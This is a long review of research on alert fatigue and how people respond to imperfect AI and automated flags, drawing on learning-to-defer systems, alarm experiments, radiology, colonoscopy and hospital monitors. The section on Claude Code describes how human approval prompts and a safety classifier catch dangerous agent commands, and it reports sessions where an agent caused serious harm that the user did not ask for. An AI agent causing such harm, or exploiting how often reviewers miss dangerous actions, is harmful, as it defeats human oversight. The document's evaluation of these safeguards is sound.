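Many of these methods treat the two errors as equally bad and let the best expert take any number of cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a system called DeCCaF. It estimates how likely each expert is to judge each case correctly, then assigns a batch of cases at once without exceeding any expert's capacity.

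Assigning cases one at a time can use up the best reviewer's time on a case that someone else could judge almost as well. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of being right about case 1 and a 90% chance on case 2, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Each has time for one case. If Ana gets case 1 because she is better at it than Ben, he is left with case 2, and their average accuracy is 77.5%. Giving Ana case 2 and Ben case 1 raises it to 90%.

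Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications for bank accounts, using nine simulated fraud analysts. In the main version, a missed fraud counted about 17.5 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer, a ratio they derived from a 5% cap on false alarms. Across six combinations of error weights and alert volumes, DeCCaF reduced the weighted total of errors by 8.4% on average. But it did no better than assigning cases at random in the version with the lowest weight on false alarms and the fewest alerts. The system also needed a lot of training data, and the researchers used about 2,900 past decisions per analyst.

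DeCCaF limits how many cases an expert receives but assumes that her accuracy stays the same throughout the day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases the expert has already judged in a session. In their simulations, her accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to send her, within a limit on her total workload. It may decide an easy case itself early on to save her attention for a harder one, or decide even a hard case itself once she is very tired.

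The table compares FALCON with the best rival method on a collection of photographs in 100 categories. Each figure is the accuracy averaged over every possible division of work between the AI and the person.

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best method that ignores fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly tires | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Tires normally | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Tires quickly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

Tracking fatigue thus helps most when people tire quickly. FALCON also outperformed the other methods when Zhang and colleagues used a fatigue curve from a real study, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. But they applied that curve to simulated reviewers judging images of colon tissue. Their model also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people recover only between sessions.

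FALCON maximises accuracy, so it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. DeCCaF weighs the two errors differently but does not model fatigue. Most triage filters need to account for both fatigue and the unequal harm of the two errors.

### What a team would have to measure

To use these models, a team needs calibrated probabilities and a cost ratio, as before. It also needs to know how long reviews take, how much those times vary and how busy its reviewers already are. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend that organisations log all the time people spend on AI output, including later repairs. For urgent items, the team must also estimate how much harm each hour of delay does and how soon someone would notice the problem without a flag.

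The most important unknown is how the share of real cases that reviewers recognise changes with the number of flags. Approval rates alone are not enough to measure this. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers of AI-written code approved more over time and wrote 28% fewer comments, but some of that change may have been justified trust. A team needs to mix cases with known answers into the normal queue. It should also vary the number of flags at random, because busy days may bring harder cases. For each case, it should record the position in the shift and the time since the reviewer's last break.

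To reliably tell 90% recognition from 80%, a team would need about 200 real cases at each workload it wants to compare. In the worked example, the team would get that many from the queue in a little over two days at a base rate of 1%, but in about 22 days at 0.1%. Someone would also have to recheck the flags that reviewers dismissed, since that is the only way to find the real cases they overlooked. Teams with very rare problems will probably have to plant test cases, and reviewers may treat those differently if they can spot them.

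## Experiments on people who receive imperfect alerts

Turan had to assume how quickly his simulated reviewer tired. Other researchers have studied how real people deal with alerts that are often wrong, including students watching a laboratory gauge, doctors using AI on scans and programmers approving an AI agent's actions. In several of these studies, people did worse when more of the alerts were false, but air traffic controllers did not.

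### Acting on alarms and relaxing without them

A person can trust an alarm system in two ways. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler call the tendency to act on an alert "compliance" and the tendency to do nothing when there is no alert "reliance". An email user complies with her assistant when she opens whatever it flags. She relies on it when she stops checking the rest of her inbox, as Siegler did.

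A perfectly rational user's compliance would depend on the filter's precision, and her reliance would depend on its false omission rate. If the filter had many false alarms but no misses, she would be slower to open flagged messages but would still ignore the rest of her inbox without worrying.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and its safe range changed every 30 seconds. In half of the 80 trials, the reading left that range, and the student had to press a key as quickly as possible.

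Eight students had no help. For the other 24, a synthesised voice announced failures, and its accuracy depended on the group:

- For eight students, it was always right.
- For eight, it announced all 40 failures but also gave a false alarm in 32 of the 40 normal trials.
- For eight, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

The students knew in advance which type of error to expect. The discrimination score in the table measures how well they told failures from normal trials, where zero is the score expected from guessing.

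| Automated aid | Discrimination score | Time to report a failure | Time after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |

Students whose aid gave many false alarms took four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students with a perfect aid. They would have been faster and more accurate with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the correct alarms. Dixon and colleagues think the students spent the extra time double-checking the gauge. The aid's precision was 56%, much higher than the 15% for the filter in the worked example.

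False alarms also reduced reliance, which the rational account does not predict. The aid in this group never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice alarm. But they did worse at the joystick task even before any alarm. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 in the group with many misses and about 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The gap between 243 and 182 could be chance, but the gap between the false-alarm group and the group with a perfect aid is too large to be chance. Misses reduced only reliance, since students whose aid missed many failures still believed its alarms at once.

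Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. A false alarm is obvious and annoying, while a miss can pass unnoticed, so people who hear many false alarms may decide the aid is bad at everything. The interruptions themselves may also have done harm, because the group with many false alarms heard 72 alarms, compared with eight for the group with many misses.

They concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses, but that ranking probably doesn't carry over to triage filters. The students could see the gauge throughout, and those whose aid missed most failures caught 95% of the failures it missed. Someone whose filter hides an email has no gauge to check. The groups were also very small, and a failure occurred in every second trial. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that false alarms slow people's responses to correct flags and distract them from other work.

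### Air traffic controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

Alarm fatigue caused by false alarms is also called the "cry wolf" effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for it in records of real work rather than in an experiment. They examined aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts that two planes might come too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% at one centre to 58% at another.

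Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower at those centres. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on almost the same data, reports that planes came too close to each other no more often where false alerts were more common. Controllers had often changed a plane's course before the alert appeared.

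The false-alert rate may be higher than these figures suggest. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of such alerts, and 91% of warnings about planes flying too low, were nuisances. They based this on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded, a looser standard than checking whether the planes were on course for a conflict.

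Comparing five centres is also a weak test, because the centres differ in traffic and staff as well as in false alerts, and a few hundred alerts could easily be too few to reveal a modest delay. Still, if a false-alert rate of around half had made controllers ignore alerts wholesale, the comparison would have shown it.

### Rare targets

A reviewer can also take every flag seriously and still fail to recognise the one that matters. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005, using a simulated baggage check, that this happens much more often when such items are rare. When they reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

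Later studies found the same pattern in other searches. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that the players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

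Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had expert mammographers read the same cancers in two settings. They missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set of images where it was common. Because the cancers were the same, the higher miss rate in clinical work can't simply be due to cancers that were harder to see.

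Part of the effect is consistent with signal detection theory, under which a reviewer should require stronger evidence when targets are rarer. The reviewer thus has her own threshold, which she raises when targets are rare, whether or not that suits the people a miss would harm. Another part is haste, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some searchers get into the habit of answering "no" too quickly.

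For a reviewer who sees only flagged items, the base rate is the filter's precision. The filter in the worked example therefore raises the share of items that matter from 1% to 15%, a benefit its error rates don't show. Lowering the threshold reduces that share, which can make her miss more of the important items she sees. At the lower threshold, the filter flagged 97 of the 100 important items with a precision of 6%, and at the higher one it flagged 73 with a precision of 42%. Suppose, using the figures of Wolfe and colleagues, that the reviewer misses 30% of important items in the first queue and 7% in the second. She then finds 68 either way, but the lower threshold gives her nearly 1,400 more false alarms to review.

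Those miss rates come from base rates of 1% and 50%, so the calculation probably exaggerates the effect. Judging a flagged email is also different from searching a cluttered image, especially if the flag comes with a reason. But the effect occurs even in radiologists, so it would be surprising if it didn't occur in people who review mostly harmless flags.

The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, which also increased false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports more success with the two remedies in its title. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether inserting known cancers among the images would make readers more sensitive, and found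 it no better than having two people screen each image. Test cases planted to measure reviewers may therefore not keep them alert.

### Approval prompts for an AI agent

When auto mode is off, Claude Code asks its user to approve actions one at a time. This comes close to flagging everything, so nearly all the prompts are harmless. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested how well people notice the dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester decided.

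The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The overlap between the two follows from Anthropic's figures:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them. Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and testers would still have had to answer all the approval prompts.

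People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who saw it late may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only the smaller part of the failure. Turan's simulated reviewer caught everything until she reached her capacity, but these testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have read the prompts closely. Fewer prompts would help with fatigue, but on these figures even a fresh reviewer would approve most dangerous commands.

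The setting may have made people look careless. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command could not damage anything of theirs. A developer with a live database at stake might read more closely, but might also be more rushed. The comparison with the classifier also covers only misses. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without the false-alarm rate. Anthropic had measured that rate separately earlier in the year, at 0.4%.

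Anthropic had an interest in the result too. It built the classifier, commissioned the study and published the figures when it announced a product change. It also reports that auto mode users at companies complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the 13.6% wrong, and the gap is far too large to be chance, but an independent team should repeat the test with developers working on their own code.

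In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. On its own, this is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one command in 100 deserved a refusal. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, which is easier to judge than whether a command is safe.

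Many users have also found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of those active on the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed altogether. Someone who switches the checks off gets no false alarms but also no warnings about dangerous commands, so a filter that flags so much that people turn it off can protect them less than one that flags little.

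Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work.

### Two colonoscopy detectors

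During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for polyps in live video from the bowel. AI detectors draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like one. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested two of these detectors at a hospital in Seoul. Both had found all 80 polyps in a set of test videos, but system A gave 3.28 false alarms a minute and system B gave 1.24. At those rates, an average inspection of 7.6 minutes would have about 25 false alarms with A and nine with B.

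Eight doctors examined 3,047 patients. The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). The table also shows how many of the patients who had something removed had no significant growth.

| | Adenoma detection rate | Removals with nothing significant |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 44.3% | 23.8% |
| System A (more false alarms) | 43.4% | 29.2% |
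| System B (fewer false alarms) | 50.4% | 21.3% |

After adjustment for age, sex and inspection time, detection was 11% higher with system B than without AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 22%. System A did not improve detection and led to more needless removals. Doctors whose own detection rates were high seemed to do slightly worse with system A (44.5%) than without it (48.7%), though that difference could be due to chance.

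The study was not randomised. Six of the hospital's 12 endoscopy rooms had AI, and a patient's group depended on the room. Patients in the three groups were similar in age, sex and bowel preparation. The doctors knew when they were using AI but didn't know the hypothesis.

The detectors also differed in more than their number of false alarms. Developers trained B on fewer images from more polyps, used only sharp frames and smoothed its output over time. B took about a second to mark a polyp, twice as long as A. Most of A's false alarms lasted between a tenth of a second and a second, long enough to catch the eye, while most of B's lasted less than a tenth of a second. B's better results may therefore come from fewer false alarms, shorter ones or something else in its design.

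Randomised trials show that AI often, but not always, improves the detection of colorectal polyps. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 such trials, with 38,986 patients. The relative gain in detection was 26% for the product ENDO-AID and 15% for GI Genius, with overlapping margins of error. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a randomised trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, the detection rate was 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without it.

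False alarms could explain some of this variation, since products' false alarm rates differ as much as those of Chung and colleagues' two systems. *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems* ran several products on the same videos and found false alarms in 0.63% to 3.80% of frames. ENDO-AID's type B, which has a stricter threshold than its type A, had a quarter of type A's false alarms but marked polyps in 53% of the frames that showed them, compared with type A's 66%. It still marked nearly 99% of the polyps at some point, because a polyp stays in view for many frames. An email filter usually has one chance with each message, so it can't cut false alarms with so little increase in misses.

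### AI triage in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial is the largest randomised test of AI triage in cancer screening. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned women to this standard process or to one in which an AI system scored their mammograms first. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

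In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They followed 105,915 women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after the last screening found nothing. These include both cancers that the screening missed and cancers that grew later.

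| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Harmless cases correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that earlier analyses of the trial had found that AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. So the screening programme caught more cancers with much less reading and about the same rate of false alarms.

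News reports, such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), went further than the trial's findings by stating that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. The trial's plausible range runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues established that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, the limit they had set beforehand.

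The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been discovered within two years. Some may be slow cancers that doctors can now treat early, and others may never have caused harm. Detecting either kind raises the sensitivity figure. Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

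MASAI's triage was much more cautious than an email filter's, because a radiologist still looked at every image. A low score meant only that one radiologist read the images instead of two. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. If nobody had read the lower-scoring images, roughly one in eight of those cancers would have been missed.

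A low score might make the remaining reader less careful. Sánchez reviews smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In MASAI, any such harm was smaller than the benefits, but the trial can't separate the effect of the triage from the effect of the marks on the images. England began a larger trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

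### When to show people the AI's assessment

A filter's designer must also decide whether to show the reviewer the AI's estimate of how likely an item is to matter. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, for a bonus of 35 cents per correct answer. They could search the web, and next to each statement they saw a calibrated probability that it was true. The probabilities came from GPT-4o, now an old model, which had no web access.

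People got 73.5% of the statements right, almost exactly what they would have scored by following the AI every time. When the AI gave a 50% probability, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment helped. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this mostly to overconfidence. People gave about the right weight to the AI's estimate but too much to their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI's estimate favored neither true nor false, though this did little harm to their accuracy.

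From these results, the researchers predicted how accurate five ways of dividing the work would be:

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 75.1% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No AI assessment | 74.8% |
| People always | The AI's probability | 73.5% |
| People always | One of three levels, like a traffic light | 73.2% |
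| People always | No AI assessment | 67.3% |

In a second stage, new participants each judged eight statements under every arrangement. All five results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions, and the arrangements ranked in the predicted order.

When people must make every decision, showing them the AI's assessment helps a lot, and a three-level rating works about as well as an exact probability. When the AI decides the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to people, showing them its assessment adds almost nothing, because an uncertain assessment carries little information. A security team would therefore lose little by leaving the score off alerts the AI is uncertain about, if its analysts behave like these participants.

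The cut-offs don't suit most triage filters. The experiment treated both errors as equally bad, and about two-thirds of the statements were true, so neither answer was rare. A filter that dismissed everything with less than a 33% chance of mattering would hide far too much for the woman with the landlord, whose threshold was 2%. The participants also learned the right answer after every statement, which reviewers rarely do.

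### Where the results agree and clash

The clearest conflict is between the results for the students and the air traffic controllers. The students' alarms were right 56% of the time and the controllers' 55%, yet only the students became slow to respond, so precision can't be the whole explanation. The controllers were professionals who followed the traffic themselves and had often acted before the alert came, so a false one gave them little information and barely disrupted their work. The students had to stop and read a difficult gauge. Most people who receive flags from a triage filter are closer to the students, since they have no independent view of what is coming in and must open each flag to judge it.

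The experiments also had different results on whether people trust AI too much or too little. Fact-checkers overruled a confident AI when they should have followed it, while Anthropic's testers approved nearly everything an AI agent asked to do. One difference is that testers could carry on with their work by clicking "approve", whereas fact-checkers had to give an answer either way and earned money for being right. Another is that the fact-checkers saw a probability they could disagree with, while a permission prompt doesn't show whether one command is riskier than the last.

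In both the laboratory study and the colonoscopy study, people whose aid raised more false alarms did worse than those with a more selective aid and no better than those with no aid, even though the less selective aid itself caught everything in testing. In Anthropic's study and the fact-checking experiment, people added little to the decisions the AI already made well. Neither result justifies hiding more items from reviewers when a miss would be very harmful, and reviewers in MASAI, the strongest trial here, saw every item.

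None of these studies randomly assigned professionals to the same filter at different thresholds, which would be the most direct test of how much harm over-flagging does. Colonoscopy may be the easiest setting for such a trial. ENDO-AID's type A and type B already differ about fourfold in false alarms and hardly at all in the polyps they find, so a hospital could randomly assign which one each patient's doctor uses.

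## Hospital records of alarms and responses

Researchers have counted hospital alarms since at least the 1980s, so hospitals have some of the longest records of how people respond to an oversensitive filter. A bedside monitor measures a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a preset limit or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. The nurse usually has other patients, so can't watch them all.

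Monitor makers deliberately set alarm limits that allow many false alarms, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*. The reason is that a stopped heart can kill a patient within minutes, while a false alarm means a short walk for a nurse. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should sound whenever the chance of a real emergency is at least 0.1%.

Hospitals can change a monitor's factory settings, and sometimes the changes cause more alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for a month. The factory limit for a fast heart rate was 150 beats a minute, but the hospital had lowered it to 130. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, with a heart rate of about 130 to 135.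 The monitor produced 15,433 alarms for the fast rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, and it averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and set the rhythm alarm to silent, but nobody did.

Nurses may not know how to make such changes. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021), Sowan, Staggers and colleagues asked 30 intensive care nurses to do 40 common tasks on the type of monitor they used at work. Only 16 managed to turn off the alarms for atrial fibrillation and irregular heart rate.

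### Where the 80% to 99% figure comes from

Papers on alarm fatigue often say that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, repeat the range from a secondary source. The range changes as papers repeat it. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* gives 85% to 99%, and Sowan and colleagues give 86% to 99.5% for false alarms alone.

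*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the original studies to find the share of alarms that were actionable, meaning they warranted special attention or treatment.

| Setting | Actionable alarms |
|---|---|
| Adult intensive care | Under 1% to 26% |
| Adult wards | 20% to 36% |
| Children's intensive care | 3% to 13% |
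| Children's ward (one study) | 1% |

The popular range therefore fits the children's units and many adult intensive care units, but it is too high for most of the adult wards. The evidence is also limited, because 23 of the 24 observational studies in the review each covered a single hospital, and only four of the 24 met the reviewers' standard for a lower risk of bias.

Drew and colleagues, in one of those four studies, found that 88.8% of the alarms they checked were false. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages, but the researchers checked only 12,671 (0.5%), covering six kinds of heart rhythm alarm. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, to 97% for an unusually slow rhythm. One patient, whose weak heart signal led to software errors, produced 45% of the checked alarms. Without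 that patient, the overall false share would still have been at least about 80%.

The popular claim also combines false alarms, such as when brushing teeth looks like a dangerous heart rhythm, with correct alarms that require no action. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues separated the two by reviewing video from a children's hospital.

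| | Children's intensive care | Children's ward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the patient | 24% | 61% |
| Right, but needed no action | 63% | 38% |
| Needed action | 13% | 1% |

The alarms in the first two rows all count as false in the sense used here, but they need different remedies. Better sensors and software can reduce the first kind. Reducing the second means changing the limits or waiting to see whether the problem passes. The San Francisco hospital had set an audible alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, although the factory setting was a silent message and guidelines recommend no treatment for this rhythm. That choice alone produced 4,361 audible alarms in the month.

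"Needed no action" is also a judgement made afterwards. An alarm counts as needless even if the nurse who checks on the baby learns from it that the baby's oxygen has recovered.

A few alarms matter a great deal. Drew and colleagues found 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these alarms were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds that would call for treatment. The 12 episodes occurred in six patients, and five of them died, including three who had do-not-resuscitate orders.

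### Do nurses slow down after many needless alarms?

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours in 2012 and 2013. They measured how long a nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window or door after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was with the patient. The table shows the typical response time in their statistical model, by the number of needless alarms for the same patient in the previous two hours.

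| Needless alarms | Children's intensive care | Children's ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

This looks like alarm fatigue, although in the raw times on the ward, the slowing came from the longest waits. The median response time fell from 9.8 minutes after few needless alarms to 8.3 minutes after 80 or more. But a quarter of alarms went unanswered for at least 18 minutes after few needless alarms, and for at least 58 minutes after 80 or more.

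The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse on a busy shift may have more alarms and less time to answer them. She may also have learned that a particular child's alarms come from a loose sensor. Waiting is then reasonable given that child's history of false alarms, but it becomes dangerous if the child's condition changes.

The same group later ran a larger study on one unit of the hospital, with 100 patients, 38 nurses and statistical adjustment for several such factors. Of 11,745 alarms, only 50 were actionable. This time, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Other things did:

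- Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms.
- They took 3.5 minutes if they had only one patient and 10.6 minutes if they had more than two.
- They took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed action and 10.7 minutes if not.

HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift. If that increase compounds, a nurse takes about three times as long to respond after eight hours. The researchers suggested that years of needless alarms might matter more than the last two hours. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in half the time of the others, which fits that idea, but new nurses may just be more cautious.

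The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that the average response to actionable alarms took less than a minute. The hospital takes this as a sign that its nurses were good at predicting which alarms mattered. Two outside experts were less reassured, and in a commentary quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, they called the overall response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital. There were so few actionable alarms that the absence of a long delay among them could easily have been luck.

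Nurses in a Dutch neonatal unit also responded selectively to alarms. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed the rooms of ten premature babies for about 2,400 hours. When no nurse was in the room, one entered within 90 seconds for 26% of critical alarms. The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted only ten seconds, though. The nurses carried devices that showed each alarm, and they were more likely to come if it continued. They also responded more quickly to unstable babies than to chronically ill ones. The study didn't test whether a run of needless alarms made nurses slower, so the low response rate isn't evidence of fatigue.

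The largest of these studies found the smallest effect on serious alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*. About 85% were technical alarms, caused by problems such as a loose electrode. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds, and this time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour. The plausible range for this increase is from one second per 67 extra alarms an hour to one second per 1,000.

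Response times increased more for less severe alarms. Their median was 132 seconds, and it rose by one second for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour, so an extra 128 alarms an hour would add about 27 seconds. Staff seem to have prioritized the most important alarms.

### Why the results differ

The studies counted different actions as a response. In Philadelphia, a nurse had to reach the room or look into it. In Sweden, someone had to confirm the alarm on a monitor, which doesn't show that they assessed the patient. The Swedish figures also include cases where someone was already at the bedside and could confirm the alarm in seconds, which the Philadelphia figures exclude.

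The studies also measured exposure differently. Bonafide and colleagues counted needless alarms from the same patient. Johansson and colleagues counted all alarms in an hour and couldn't tell true alarms from false ones. A nurse may distrust one patient's monitor and still respond quickly to another's. More staff were on duty when there were more alarms, which could have hidden some of the slowing.

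Paine and colleagues describe a study of adult surgical patients that points to the same distinction. Nurses took 58 seconds to respond to patients in the top quarter for total alarms, compared with 42 to 45 seconds for the rest. But the number of false alarms had no clear link with response time. Workload could explain that pattern.

These records show that nurses ignore or postpone many alarms and choose which ones with some skill. The evidence that recent false alarms cause the delay is much weaker. In the laboratory, students did slow down after false alarms, but they had no patient history to guide them.

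### Warnings in medical software

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drugs that interact. Doctors can usually override a warning by clicking past it. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found override rates of 49% to 96%.

Overriding a warning can be the correct decision. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* that doctors overrode about 53% of warnings. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy warnings but only 12% for warnings about patients with poor kidney function. A hospital therefore can't tell from the override rate alone which warnings to remove.

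*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) uses three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians to examine what makes clinicians stop accepting alerts. The results were clearest for reminders about care, such as those for overdue tests. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one in the same visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year.

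The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to how often they accepted reminders, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. This suggests clinicians were not simply getting tired. A repeated reminder often contains something they have already considered, so ignoring it may be sensible. Clinicians weren't randomly assigned to receive more reminders, and patients who trigger many of them tend to have more complicated problems. Removing repeats is still promising, because it gives clinicians less to read without hiding new information.

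A sepsis model from Epic, a major American supplier of electronic health records, became the best-known case of a predictive alert performing badly. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

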